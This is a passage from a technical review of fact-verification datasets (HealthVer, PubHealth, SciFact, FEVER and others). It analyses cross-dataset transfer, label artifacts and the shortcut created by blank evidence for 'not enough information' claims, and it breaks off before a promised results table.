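The researchers also trained T5, another pretrained language model, on HealthVer's claims without evidence. It reached 50.0% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 48.67, compared with 80.69% and 79.60 when it saw the evidence. Sarrouti and colleagues interpret the drop as showing that the claims' wording does not contain enough cues for correct classification. But the wording evidently contains some cues, because 50% is ten points above the accuracy of giving the same answer to every claim. The claim-only model also scored 12 points higher on macro-F1 than the FEVER-trained model, which did see the evidence. Since training and test claims answer the same 80 questions,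 a model can learn which statements about masks or vitamins the literature usually supports. Some of the advantage of training on HealthVer probably comes from this knowledge rather than from better reading of evidence.

In the other direction, the HealthVer-trained model scored 60.97 on FEVER. The difference in subject matter between Wikipedia and COVID-19 research is the same in both directions, so it cannot by itself explain why one direction works so much better. FEVER is also an easier test set, with an in-domain score of about 89 in the tests by Pan and colleagues, which leaves a transferred model more room to do well.

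Later work often uses a different version of the data, hosted on Hugging Face, that pairs each claim with a full abstract instead of selected passages. HealthVer scores in later papers are therefore not directly comparable with these.

### PubHealth: a health dataset with other labels

PubHealth also contains health claims, many of them taken from existing sources rather than written for the dataset. Yet of the datasets paired with HealthVer, it had the worst transfer in both directions, largely because of how its labels were produced.

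Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, started with 39,301 claims: 27,578 from five fact-checking sites such as Snopes and PolitiFact, 9,023 headlines from the health pages of the Associated Press and Reuters, and 2,700 from HealthNewsReview, a site that graded medical journalism. They kept the entries that used more than three terms from a list of about 7,000 health terms and dropped very short or very long claims, which left 11,832.

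The fact-checking and review sites used 141 different verdicts, which Kotonya and Toni reduced to *true*, *false*, *mixture* and *unproven*. They labelled all the news headlines true without checking them individually, because they considered the agencies reputable. These headlines account for 4,103 of the 6,176 true claims. A model can therefore label many claims correctly without judging any evidence, by recognising the style of a newswire headline such as "Families tell U.S. lawmakers of heparin deaths", but this does not help on HealthVer.

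The labels from HealthNewsReview have a different problem, because they come from ratings of how complete a story was. The site gave each story up to five stars, and Kotonya and Toni converted zero to two stars to false, three to mixture, and four or five to true. Schwitzer, the site's founder, lists ten criteria, including whether a story discusses costs, quantifies harms, compares alternatives and uses independent sources. According to CJR's *Mixed Grades for Medical Coverage* (2011), two stars meant that a story met 21% to 40% of them. An accurate report of a drug trial that left out the price, the side effects and the alternatives could enter PubHealth as a false claim. The site supplied 839 of the 3,570 false claims, or nearly a quarter.

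To train a three-label model on PubHealth, Sarrouti and colleagues converted true to SUPPORTS, both false and mixture to REFUTES, and unproven to NEUTRAL. One of the mixture claims is "FDA allows marketing of cooling cap to reduce hair loss during chemotherapy", which reports a decision by the US drug regulator. The conversion trains the model to label this claim REFUTES.

The conversion also gives PubHealth a very different label mix from HealthVer's. About 52% of PubHealth claims become SUPPORTS, 45% REFUTES and 3% NEUTRAL, compared with 37%, 23% and 40% in HealthVer's test set. True claims are the largest group in Kotonya and Toni's counts by website, although both papers describe PubHealth as mostly false claims. The PubHealth-trained model had a macro-recall of 34.0, about what guessing would achieve, and the label counts imply that it found 66% to 73% of the refuted pairs. It probably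 answered "refuted" to most pairs regardless of the evidence.

The evidence differs too. Kotonya and Toni attach a journalist's explanation to each claim. For a fact-check, the explanation is often a summary that states the verdict, and for a news headline, it is the opening paragraph of the same article. Training on such texts gives a model few examples of comparing a claim with a research finding.

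Models trained on other datasets also do poorly on PubHealth. Pan and colleagues tested models trained on seven other sets of claims, and the best reached a macro-F1 of 21.97 on PubHealth, compared with 72.10 for a model trained on PubHealth. The model trained on HealthVer scored 29.37, higher than any of the seven, although the model and the label conversion differ. Its low score is therefore weak evidence that models learn something narrow from HealthVer, but it does show that a shared subject is not enough for transfer.

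### Adjusting for training size

The datasets differ greatly in size. FEVER has 145,449 training examples, HealthVer 10,590 and SciFact 809. Sarrouti and colleagues tried to allow for this when comparing how well the datasets transfer to each other. They write $Z_{i,j}$ for the accuracy of a model trained on dataset $i$ and tested on dataset $j$, and subtract the accuracy in the opposite direction:

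$$\Delta_{i,j}=Z_{i,j}-Z_{j,i}$$

They then multiply the difference by a factor that depends on the training set sizes $s_i$ and $s_j$:

$$\Delta^{a}_{i,j}=\Delta_{i,j}\times\exp\left(\delta\,\frac{s_j-s_i}{s_i+s_j}\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is $+1$ if the difference is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. The factor enlarges the difference when the better dataset is smaller and shrinks it when the better dataset is larger.

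HealthVer's score of 54.81 is 15.48 points higher than SciFact's 39.33, but HealthVer had 13 times as many training examples (10,590 against 809). Adjusting for this multiplies the difference by $e^{(809 - 10{,}590)/(10{,}590 + 809)} = e^{-0.858}$, or about 0.424, which leaves 6.56 points, less than half the original difference.

The formula expresses a reasonable intuition, but the factor was not estimated from any experiment. Because an exponential is always positive, the factor can never reverse the order of two datasets. It also produces impossible values. HealthVer's advantage over FEVER grows from 25.18 points to 58.92, and if that were a real difference in accuracy, the HealthVer model would have to score more than 99% on FEVER. Even the plain difference is hard to interpret, since it compares scores on two different tests, and a dataset's advantage looks larger if the other dataset's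 test is easy.

Kumar (2026), in *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, removed the effect of size by training on 1,008 examples from each of the two datasets. A biomedical encoder reached 61.1% accuracy on SciFact after training on HealthVer, and 40.3% in the opposite direction. This 20.8-point gap is larger than the original 15.48, whereas the formula predicts a smaller one. The encoder and the SciFact test data differ from those of Sarrouti and colleagues, so the figures don't match exactly, but HealthVer's advantage does not depend on its size. Kumar attributes the advantage to SciFact's NEI examples, which come without evidence.

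### Claims with several facts

Sarrouti and colleagues suggest that HealthVer transfers better partly because its claims are more complex. They count a claim as complex if it contains several facts. For example, "Dogs and cats can get covid, but cats are more susceptible to infection" contains three. To compare datasets automatically, they averaged the output of three tools: one that extracts subject-relation-object triples, a BERT model that recognises relations between entities, and one that counts verb phrases.

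A manual check of the 370 HealthVer claims with the highest averages found that 75% of claims with an average of at least four contained several facts, as did 100% of those above 10.67. By this average, HealthVer has a larger proportion of complex claims than FEVER, SciFact or PubHealth at every level of complexity.

The paper notes that some relations are side details that do not make a claim harder to check, that the tools cannot separate these from the main relations, and that all three tools make mistakes. It therefore uses the measure only to compare datasets. Longer sentences usually have more verbs and entities, so HealthVer's longer claims may explain some of its lead. The manual check covered only HealthVer, so the tools may be more or less accurate on FEVER's short sentences.

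Sarrouti and colleagues do not report how accuracy varies with claim complexity, so the suggestion that complex claims improve training remains a guess. Their error analysis does show that such claims are hard. In three of the seven errors they print, the evidence addresses only one fact in the claim. One of the three is the ferret claim, which the model labeled REFUTES.

Other errors arose because the claim and evidence used different words. The model answered NEUTRAL when the claim was about "people with diabetes" and the evidence was about "type 2 diabetic patics". It also failed to connect "ACE inhibitors" with the abbreviation "ACEIs". Sarrouti and colleagues found that most errors occurred where claim and evidence had few words in common, but they give no counts, so the relative importance of these causes is unknown. Because the model was trained on HealthVer, its errors show what remains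 difficult after training on this kind of claim, and a FEVER-trained model may make different ones.

Some of the model's published errors may come from the labels. The model classified "coronavirus is man-made" as neutral, as FEVER's guidelines would probably require. It classified the claim about surgical masks as SUPPORTS, which is natural given evidence that masks greatly reduced transmission.

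### What the experiment can separate

The experiment shows that BERT-base learns very little from FEVER or SciFact that helps on HealthVer, but can learn the task from HealthVer itself. It does not isolate the cause, because topic, wording, label mix, labelling rules, evidence and training set size all differ between the datasets at once. The figures still help narrow down the possible causes.

Label shift can explain almost none of the SciFact-trained model's poor performance on HealthVer. In SciFact's training set, 41% of claims are supported, 21% refuted and 38% NEI, nearly the same mix as in HealthVer's test set, yet the model scored only 36.62. FEVER's mix differs more from HealthVer's, so label shift may lower a FEVER-trained model's score somewhat.

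By a rough estimate, the rule on partial support explains only part of the 34-point accuracy gap between the FEVER-trained and HealthVer-trained models. The manual check implies that at least 15% of HealthVer's claims state several facts. If the same share of the 671 supported test pairs involve such claims, and the evidence in each covers only part of the claim, the rule affects about 100 pairs, or 5.5 points of accuracy. The true share is probably higher, because nobody checked the claims outside the top 370, so the effect could be two or three times as large, but that would still be smaller than the gap.

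The effects of topic and wording are harder to separate from that of training size. SciFact is much closer to HealthVer in subject than FEVER is, yet training on either gave almost identical scores. That could mean that subject matters little, or that the benefit of SciFact's biomedical claims was offset by FEVER's 180-fold larger training set. Training on a FEVER sample of SciFact's size would have helped to decide between these explanations, but Sarrouti and colleagues did not do this. Relabelling a few hundred HealthVer pairs under FEVER's rules would directly measure how much the labelling differences lower scores.

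## Eleven datasets compared: when FEVER training carries over

Pan and colleagues trained the same model on one dataset at a time, tested it on the others, and found that FEVER was often the best training data available. This was despite FEVER's claims differing from health claims in subject and labelling rules, and often giving away their labels through their wording. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) had earlier measured how strong these wording cues are, and its results make FEVER look like poor preparation for real-world claims.

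### Words that give away the label

Schuster and colleagues trained BERT on FEVER's claims without any evidence. The model labelled 61.7% of the development set correctly, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer. NSMN, a leading system that read the evidence, scored 69.7%, only eight points more.

To find the cues, the researchers scored every two-word phrase $w$ against every label $l$ by local mutual information:

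$$\text{LMI}(w,l)=p(w,l)\cdot\log\frac{p(l\mid w)}{p(l)}$$

The logarithm is positive when a label is more common among claims with the phrase than among all claims, and the first factor favours frequent phrases. The top phrases for REFUTES were mostly negations. Of the training claims containing "did not", 83% were refuted, as were 90% of those with "yet to" and 88% of those with "failed to", although only a fifth of all training claims are refuted. FEVER's interface discouraged annotators from simply adding "not", but these phrases also negate a claim. They predicted the label equally well in the development set, so relying on them did not lower a model's score there.

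BERT was pretrained partly on Wikipedia, so some of its claim-only accuracy might come from facts it learned there. Schuster and colleagues checked this with InferSent, an older network that has no such knowledge when it starts from random word vectors. It still scored 54.1%, compared with 57.3% with pretrained vectors. They concluded that world knowledge was not the main reason for the claim-only baseline's success.

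They then built a test on which the cues are useless. For "Tim Roth is an English actor" and its supporting evidence, they wrote a second claim, "Tim Roth is an American actor", and a version of the evidence that calls him American. Each claim agrees with its own evidence and contradicts the other's, which gives two supported pairs and two refuted ones. Every claim appears once with each label, so a claim-only model can do no better than chance. The symmetric test set has 956 pairs, built from 239 original pairs.

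| Model trained on FEVER | Accuracy on FEVER's supported and refuted claims (%) | Accuracy on the symmetric set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8 | 58.7 |
| ESIM | 80.8 | 55.9 |
| BERT | 86.2 | 58.3 |

The drop measures more than word cues. Much of the rewritten evidence is false, so a model that remembers Roth's nationality may trust its memory over the text. Newer models have the same weakness. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) repeatedly deleted the sentences a language model had cited and asked for a new verdict. The right answer was then usually NEI, but the models often kept their original verdict. They propose training a model on each claim twice, once with its evidence and once with the evidence removed and NEI as the correct answer.

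Schuster and colleagues tried to weaken the cues by giving more weight to training examples that go against them, such as supported claims containing "did not". After reweighting, refuted claims made up only 35% of the total weight of claims containing that phrase. BERT's accuracy on the symmetric set rose from 58.3% to 61.6%, and its accuracy on FEVER fell from 86.2% to 84.6%. Later methods did somewhat better, and the highest score listed in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) is 66%.

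Two other results weaken the case against FEVER. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), a claim-only RoBERTa model reached 61.5% on FEVER and one with evidence reached 88.9%, so this stronger model gained 27 points from the evidence. On MultiFC and Liar-Plus, two collections of claims from fact-checking sites, the same paper found that the claim-only model beat the one given a second text. Wording cues therefore also occur in claims that were not written for a dataset, although according to the paper FEVER's are more troublesome because they come from the way annotators made the claims.

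### Training on one dataset, testing on the others

Pan and colleagues got 11 datasets from eight collections of claims by making two versions of FEVER, Climate-FEVER and SciFact, one with a few selected sentences as evidence and one with a longer text. Three of the collections, FEVER, VitaminC and FoolMeTwice, contain claims written about Wikipedia content. The FoolMeTwice claims come from a multiplayer game. The other five, which they classed as found claims, are Climate-FEVER (claims about climate change from the web), SciFact, PubHealth, COVID-Fact and FAVIQ (claims converted from real users' questions). HealthVer is not included.

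On the eight of the 11 versions that have three labels, the best transferred model scored on average 20.8% below the in-domain model in relative terms, or about 16 points of macro-F1. The gap varied very widely. The table gives the macro-F1 of models trained and tested on versions with selected sentences. Where the training and test data are the same, the figure is the in-domain score.

| Training data | Training examples | Climate-FEVER | SciFact | PubHealth |
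|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 145,327 | 48.70 | 56.15 | 21.61 |
| VitaminC | 370,653 | 44.40 | 50.55 | 21.97 |
| Climate-FEVER | 6,140 | 62.54 | 39.39 | 8.47 |
| SciFact | 868 | 32.50 | 54.27 | 4.49 |
| PubHealth | 8,370 | 24.18 | 42.03 | 72.10 |

FEVER and VitaminC were the best outside sources for all three targets. Across all pairs, models trained on crowd-written claims lost 36.9% of the in-domain score on found claims, while models trained on one set of found claims lost 56% on another. Pan and colleagues call this counter-intuitive because critics had dismissed crowd-written claims as unrepresentative of real misinformation.

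Comparing FEVER with VitaminC suggests that word cues in FEVER explain only a small part of the loss on other datasets. VitaminC pairs each claim with two nearly identical pieces of evidence, only one of which supports it, so the claim's wording is a much poorer guide to the label. If cues were the main reason FEVER-trained models fail elsewhere, models trained on VitaminC should do much better there. They did worse than FEVER-trained models on Climate-FEVER and SciFact and about the same on PubHealth, despite having more than twice as many training examples. They did better on COVID-Fact, with an F1 of 70 against 64. The datasets also differ in their label mix, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cues.

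The length of the evidence made a larger difference. Pan and colleagues kept the same FEVER claims and labels but replaced the selected sentences, which average 36 tokens, with Wikipedia passages averaging 369. The trained model's score fell from 56.15 to 28.10 on SciFact and from 21.61 to 9.05 on PubHealth. A model trained on long passages has to learn to find the relevant sentence as well as judge the claim against it, and it evidently learned the judging less well.

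### How much of FEVER's advantage is size

FEVER has 167 times as many training examples as SciFact. To remove this advantage, Pan and colleagues retrained their models on 800 examples from each dataset. The FEVER-trained model's score on SciFact fell from 56.15 to 19.64. Models trained on found claims now did slightly better on other found claims than models trained on written claims did. The researchers concluded that FEVER's size contributes a lot to its success.

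The test is of limited use because many of the small models had not learned the task. The model trained on 800 FEVER examples scored 16.68 on FEVER, almost the same as the 16.67 a model would get by always giving the same answer, since the three labels are equally common in that test. Its score of 19.64 on SciFact is almost exactly what a model would get by always answering "supported". These results show that 800 examples were too few for this model and training procedure, so they can't settle whether a small set of written claims is less useful for training than a small set of found claims.

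A second experiment gives a better idea of the effect of training-set size. As a control for a test of machine-generated claims, Pan and colleagues trained on a random sample of FEVER the same size as the generated data. They generated six claims for each piece of evidence, so the sample for SciFact probably had about 5,000 examples.

| FEVER training examples | Macro-F1 on SciFact |
|---|---|
| 800 | 19.64 |
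| About 5,000 | 47.57 |
| 145,327 | 56.15 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first 5,000 or so FEVER examples, and the next 140,000 add less than nine points. Models trained on the mid-sized FEVER sample also did better on SciFact than models trained on all of Climate-FEVER or PubHealth, which scored 39.39 and 42.03 with at least as many examples. FEVER therefore seems to have some advantage beyond its size, at least when SciFact is the target.

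Kumar found similarly diminishing returns when training on HealthVer. Increasing the training set from 1,008 examples to 10,590 raised a biomedical encoder's macro-F1 from 62.4 to 81.9 on HealthVer, but only from 53.3 to 60.8 on SciFact. Much of what a model gains from extra examples is evidently specific to the dataset they come from. The choice of model made a bigger difference to the SciFact score. Mistral-7B, a general language model with about seven billion parameters, scored 69.3 after training on the same 1,008 HealthVer examples.

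### Dropping the third label

Pan and colleagues repeated the experiment, training and testing only on supported and refuted claims. The FEVER-trained model's scores rose by more than 30 points on all three targets. Part of that rise occurs because guessing is easier with two labels than with three, so the table also gives the approximate score for picking labels at random, calculated from the label frequencies.

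| Test data | Three labels | Random guessing | Two labels | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate-FEVER | 48.70 | 30 | 80.21 | 48 |
| SciFact | 56.15 | 33 | 87.37 | 49 |
| PubHealth | 21.61 | 28 | 58.25 | 49 |

On SciFact and Climate-FEVER, the FEVER-trained model was good at telling support from contradiction, even though it had not seen their subjects in training. It lost most of its points on NEI, which Pan and colleagues attribute to confusion between refuted and NEI claims. On PubHealth, the model did poorly even without NEI, scoring only nine points above guessing.

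Wright and colleagues found the same weakness in a different way. Their FEVER-trained model, which read whole abstracts, had an F1 of only 21.0 on SciFact. Its precision was 86% but its recall was 12%, so it was usually right when it gave a verdict but answered NEI far too often. They then used SciFact's training data to adjust only the threshold for answering NEI, and the F1 rose to 67.8. The same model trained on SciFact scored 77.7. The adjustment thus closed about 47 points of the 57-point gap, which means that the model had already learned most of what it needed and its threshold was poorly set for SciFact.

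The pattern extends to HealthVer, but more weakly. *Multiple Evidence Combination for Fact-Checking of Health-Related Information* (Deka, Jurek-Loughrey and P, 2023) tested models on HealthVer's supported and refuted pairs only. A model trained on SciFact scored 62.5, 12 points below one trained on HealthVer, which scored 74.6. With all three labels, Sarrouti and colleagues had measured a gap of 37 points between the same two datasets, but the two teams used different encoders, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Random guessing would score about 49 on the two-label test, so the SciFact-trained model covered only about half the distance from guessing to the in-domain score, which means SciFact's claims still differ from HealthVer's in some way besides NEI.

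### Biomedical pretraining

An encoder pretrained on many biomedical papers should be better at matching a term in a claim to its synonym in an abstract. Pan and colleagues compared BERT with BioBERT, pretrained on biology papers, and SciBERT, pretrained on scholarly papers. After training on Wikipedia claims, BioBERT scored on average 21% higher than BERT on Climate-FEVER, SciFact and PubHealth, and SciBERT scored 13% higher.

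These are relative gains on low scores. BioBERT's average advantage was about six points, and more than half of it came from the models trained on FEVER's long passages, where BERT did very badly. After training on FEVER's selected sentences, BioBERT scored lower than BERT on SciFact (38.36 versus 39.72). The larger, general-purpose RoBERTa-large scored 56.15 in the same test.

Experiments with in-domain training support the same conclusion. When Wadden and colleagues fine-tuned four encoders on SciFact, SciBERT reached an accuracy of 69.2% and BioMedRoBERTa 71.7%, compared with 62.9% for RoBERTa-base and 75.7% for RoBERTa-large. On HealthVer, Sarrouti and colleagues got a macro-F1 of 77.2 from SciBERT, 74.6 from BioBERT and 73.5 from BERT, while the general-purpose T5 scored 79.6. Specialist vocabulary seems to help a little among models of similar size, and a better general model can help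 more.

Deka and colleagues went further by also training a biomedical encoder, PubMedBERT, on the reasoning task. They used MNLI and then MedNLI, a similar collection of medical sentence pairs, but no fact-checking data. The model scored 79.7 on SciFact but only 35.4 on HealthVer, about the same as Sarrouti and colleagues' FEVER-trained BERT. The researchers attribute the gap to the source of the evidence, since SciFact's comes from PubMed, like the encoder's pretraining text, and HealthVer's does not. However, most of the papers in HealthVer's source collection come from PubMed Central. A likelier reason is that they dropped the SciFact claims without evidence sentences, which removed every NEI (not enough information) claim from that test, while HealthVer's neutral pairs stayed in.

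### A few examples from the target

The most reliable remedy that Pan and colleagues tested was to continue training on 150 examples from the target dataset, 50 for each label. The first column of scores below is for a model trained only on those 150 examples.

| Test data | 150 target examples only | FEVER only | FEVER, then 150 target examples | Full target training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate-FEVER | 10.75 | 48.70 | 51.84 | 62.54 |
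| SciFact | 33.38 | 56.15 | 76.39 | 54.27 |
| PubHealth | 43.62 | 21.61 | 40.90 | 72.10 |

On SciFact, a model trained first on FEVER and then on 150 SciFact examples scored 22 points higher than one trained on the full SciFact training set. Pan and colleagues write that, for every target dataset, training on a source dataset first worked better than using the 150 examples alone. In their own results, though, the model did slightly better on PubHealth without FEVER.

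This fits the gain that Wadden and colleagues got on SciFact by training on FEVER first (81.9% accuracy, against 75.7% with SciFact alone). Of the 44 pairs that only the model with FEVER training got right, the model trained on SciFact alone had labelled 36 NOINFO. Wadden and colleagues concluded that FEVER training helps a model recognise support or contradiction when general phrases signal it, such as "is associated with" or "has an important role in". It did not help with picking out the relevant sentences in an abstract, which depends more on scientific vocabulary (F1 was 69.7 with both datasets and 72.1 with SciFact alone).

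FEVER therefore works best as a first stage of training, but it does not always help. Adding FEVER data lowered performance on COVID-Fact by 12 points.

### Machine-generated training claims

If nobody has labelled any claims in the target field, a model can generate labelled claims for training. Pan and colleagues trained BART, a text-generating model, to produce a FEVER claim from a piece of evidence and a desired label. They then gave it evidence from each target dataset, had it generate claims for all three labels, and trained a classifier on the results.

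The classifiers scored on average 24.9% higher than the FEVER-trained one, but nearly all of that gain came from PubHealth, where the score rose from 21.61 to 69.82. The gain was about 3% over the other four targets, and on SciFact with selected sentences the score fell slightly, from 56.15 to 54.63.

On PubHealth, the classifier trained on generated data came within about two points of the in-domain score without seeing any PubHealth labels. Pan and colleagues suggest that the balanced supply of NEI claims explains this, but 26% of FEVER's claims are also NEI, so a lack of them cannot explain why the FEVER-trained model did so badly. The generated data also included PubHealth's unusual evidence, which consists of journalists' explanations averaging 138 tokens. Unfamiliar evidence may therefore have lowered the FEVER-trained model's score in this experiment more than PubHealth's odd labels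 did.

Two annotators checked 90 generated claims for each of four datasets and found that about 30% did not have the intended label. Most errors were mix-ups between refuted and NEI claims, and about 5% of the claims were incomplete or unreadable. Many of the rest were trivial, such as "Gilbert Rothschild was a person". The wrong labels probably limited what the classifier could learn. It reached only 59.00 with 150 real SciFact examples added, compared with 76.39 for the FEVER-trained model.

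Wright and colleagues generated claims for SciFact from citation sentences. They paired the claims with the cited abstract for support, altered them for refutation, and used the citing paper's own abstract for NEI. A classifier trained on these examples scored about 71, three points above the FEVER-trained model with its adjusted threshold. Annotators accepted 44% of the claims from one generator and 12% from another, but classifiers trained on the two sets scored almost the same.

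Newer generators make far fewer labelling errors. For *SynClaimEval* (2025), three annotators checked 540 generated claims and agreed with the intended label for 97% to 99% of them, depending on the label. Label accuracy does not measure whether such claims resemble what people post about health.

### Are SciFact's claims found or written?

Much of the evidence that FEVER training carries over depends on SciFact. Wadden and colleagues and Pan and colleagues classify SciFact's claims as natural, while Sarrouti and colleagues call them synthetic. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) describes them as expert-written and distinguishes curated claims from those made on social media. Wright and colleagues found that a claim-only model trained on SciFact did well above chance on its development set, which suggests that the negations written for the dataset contain some cues to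 the correct label.

Pan and colleagues count SciFact's claims as found when they report an average loss of 36.9% from written to found claims. Counting them as written raises that loss to 45%, the figure for Climate-FEVER and PubHealth, because the loss is only 23% when SciFact is the target. The FEVER-trained model's best results, the 56 that matched the in-domain score and the 87 with two labels, are both on SciFact, so they show transfer from one set of written claims to another.

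Written claims are still better training data than found claims. With SciFact excluded, models trained on one set of found claims lost an average of 71% on another, although this average rests on only four pairings between Climate-FEVER and PubHealth. The results therefore support using FEVER when no labelled claims from the target exist, but they give much less reason to expect the model to work well on health claims from the web.

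The same distinction applies to more recent successes. In *Reasoning-CV* (2025), a fine-tuned eight-billion-parameter model whose home dataset was the Wikipedia-based FEVEROUS beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on SciFact and VitaminC, with and without the NEI label. Both test sets contain written claims. *DecomposeRL* (2026) includes PubHealth among its 11 test sets, but it also uses PubHealth for training and reduces every dataset to two labels, so its scores do not measure direct transfer to found health claims.

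## The "not enough information" label and the missing-evidence shortcut

Models trained on FEVER lost most of their points on SciFact's "not enough information" (NEI) claims, and this may be partly because of how NEI examples are built. A supported or refuted claim comes with sentences that annotators marked as settling it. An NEI claim has none, so the experimenter must decide what text, if any, the model reads instead. The model then learns to associate that kind of text with the label, and it may look nothing like the inconclusive evidence in another dataset.

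### What the model reads when nothing settles the claim

Thorne and colleagues filled in the missing evidence for FEVER's NEI claims with either a random sentence from Wikipedia or a sentence from the page that their search component ranked closest to the claim. In a test that used the annotators' own sentences for the other two labels, their stronger model got 88.0% of claims right when trained with random sentences and 80.8% when trained with nearest-page sentences.

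The order reversed in the full system, which had to search for its evidence. The model trained with random sentences got 50.4% of claims right, and the other model got 52.1%. When an answer also had to come with correct evidence, the scores were 23.5% and 32.6%. Thorne and colleagues found that training with random sentences lowered recall on NEI claims. Search results are usually about the right subject even when they don't show whether the claim is true, and the model labelled such text as support or refutation.

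Wadden and colleagues paired each of SciFact's NEI claims with the sentences from the cited abstract whose wording was most similar to the claim. Their 75.7% accuracy on SciFact was therefore measured partly on NEI claims with real, related text.

Sarrouti and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that FEVER and SciFact supply no evidence for the "not enough information" label. Researchers have to select the missing text themselves, and results change with the method they use. Sarrouti and colleagues gave this as their reason for annotating passages for all three labels in HealthVer.

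The problem is worst when experimenters give the model only the annotated evidence sentences. Every supported or refuted SciFact claim then comes with some text, while the evidence field for every "not enough information" (NEI) claim is empty. A model can label all the NEI claims correctly by checking for an empty field, without comparing claims with evidence.

Using full abstracts avoids this, because every claim has a cited abstract, whatever its label. MULTIVERS, a later model by Wadden and colleagues, reads SciFact this way. Of its 1,258 training pairs from SciFact, 485 are NEI, and each of those includes an abstract that annotators had read and judged inconclusive. But the model must also find the relevant sentences. In their original SciFact experiments, Wadden and colleagues found that a classifier that read whole abstracts was not competitive with one that read selected sentences.

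### Training on blank evidence

Kumar's experiment with equal training sets, 1,008 examples each from SciFact and HealthVer, also shows how much blank evidence hurts performance on another dataset. The four models were BioLinkBERT, a biomedical encoder, and three general language models with three to seven billion parameters: Phi-3-mini, Qwen2.5-3B and Mistral-7B. Kumar fine-tuned the language models with QLoRA, which saves memory by compressing the original network, keeping its weights fixed and training a small set of added weights.

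In Kumar's version of the SciFact training data, the evidence averaged 215 characters for the 492 supported examples and 227 for the 273 refuted ones. All 243 "not enough information" (NEI) examples had an empty evidence field, as did the NEI examples in the test data. Kumar describes using only the annotated sentences as standard practice and cites the SciFact paper by Wadden and colleagues, but they filled the field for NEI examples with sentences similar to the claim. The empty fields therefore come from how Kumar prepared the data, not from SciFact itself.

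All four SciFact-trained models scored an F1 of 100 on SciFact's NEI claims. On HealthVer's neutral pairs, BioLinkBERT scored 0.3, Phi-3-mini 8.0, Mistral-7B 20.1 and Qwen2.5-3B 27.5. Of the 727 neutral pairs, BioLinkBERT labelled 647 as supported, 79 as refuted and only one as NEI.

One of Kumar's SciFact examples is the claim "Statins increase blood cholesterol", which has an empty evidence field and the correct label NEI. The fine-tuned Mistral-7B answered NEI, while GPT-4o, which had no training on the task, answered "refuted" from general medical knowledge. Kumar concludes that fine-tuning teaches a model to attend to the evidence, but a model that had only learned to answer NEI when the evidence field is empty would give the same answer.

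### Does the collapse go only one way?

Kumar argues that the blank evidence explains the poor transfer, rather than a difference in domain, because a domain difference should hurt transfer in both directions and only the SciFact-trained models collapsed.

The claim that transfer collapses in only one direction is based on comparing a model's score on the dataset it was trained on with its score on the other. Mistral-7B trained on SciFact fell from a macro-F1 of 88.4 on SciFact to 44.4 on HealthVer, a source drop of 44 points. When trained on HealthVer, it rose from 65.2 on HealthVer to 69.3 on SciFact. But every fine-tuned model had a much higher in-domain score on SciFact than on HealthVer, which enlarges the first drop. The table gives the transfer gaps instead, calculated from Kumar's macro-F1 scores.

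| Model | Trained and tested on HealthVer | SciFact to HealthVer | Transfer gap | Trained and tested on SciFact | HealthVer to SciFact | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLinkBERT | 62.4 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 87.5 | 53.3 | 34.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 65.1 | 36.0 | 29.1 | 86.4 | 59.2 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53.6 | 43.2 | 10.4 | 86.8 | 37.9 | 48.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.2 | 44.4 | 20.8 | 88.4 | 69.3 | 19.1 |

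For three of the models, the gaps in the two directions differ by at most four points. Qwen2.5-3B lost far more when transferred to SciFact, the direction Kumar describes as robust. By this measure, the collapse occurs in both directions, and the results do not rule out a difference in domain.

The blank also distorts this comparison by inflating the SciFact in-domain score. A perfect NEI score contributes 33.3 points to macro-F1. If Mistral-7B had scored 62.7 on SciFact's NEI claims, as it did on HealthVer's, with its other label scores unchanged, its in-domain score would have been about 76. The gap going to SciFact would be only about 7 points, compared with 21 going to HealthVer, and the asymmetry would return. The same adjustment for BioLinkBERT gives gaps of 26 and 31 points, which are still similar.

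This adjustment probably goes too far, because the HealthVer-trained models were also tested on SciFact claims with blank evidence fields. Mistral-7B's score of 74.3 on those claims shows that it often answers NEI when given no evidence, which is easier than recognising that a relevant passage is inconclusive. The score would probably fall if the fields contained real text. Repeating the experiment with sentences from the cited abstracts in both the training and test data would show how large the asymmetry is.

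An asymmetry would not rule out a domain difference, because it can also arise when one dataset covers a wider range of claims, as Saakyan and colleagues argued about COVID-Fact. Wadden and colleagues also found a loss that NEI pairs cannot explain. When they tested MULTIVERS on whole abstracts without those pairs, it lost 15.7 points going from SciFact to HealthVer and 15.8 going the other way.

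The per-label scores are better evidence for the shortcut than the asymmetry is. On HealthVer, the neutral label accounts for about 14 of Mistral-7B's 21 lost points and 25 of BioLinkBERT's 31. The total losses are similar on SciFact, but BioLinkBERT's biggest loss there was on refuted claims, where its F1 was 21.9 instead of 75.6.

BioLinkBERT has another problem on HealthVer besides the shortcut. Its scores and the label counts imply that it answered "supported" for about 1,500 of the 1,823 pairs, and that it found about 87% of the supported pairs but only 36% of the refuted ones. Its average recall on the two labels is 61%, compared with 50% for guessing between them, so it had learned only a little about telling them apart. Kumar's claim that it had learned nothing except the blank is therefore a little too strong.

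### Changing only the NEI evidence

Kumar's two datasets differ in topic, wording and labelling rules as well as in their NEI evidence. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, removed those differences by working within SciFact. They built five versions of the dataset that differ only in the text attached to NEI claims:

- **Placeholder:** a short fixed marker in place of evidence.
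- **Predictable position:** sentences that are not evidence, taken from regular places in a document.
- **Unrelated:** text that belongs to a different claim or document.
- **Cited paper:** text from the paper cited for the claim, but not the part that would settle it.
- **Near miss:** text that a keyword search ranked highly because it shares many words with the claim, filtered to keep only insufficient passages.

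Each version has the same 76 supported, 40 refuted and 61 NEI test examples, and no claim appears in both the training and the test data. The researchers trained the encoder DeBERTa on each version and tested it on all five. The table gives the F1 on NEI, averaged over three training runs. The number under each test version is the average token length of its NEI evidence, calculated partly from the averages for whole test sets.

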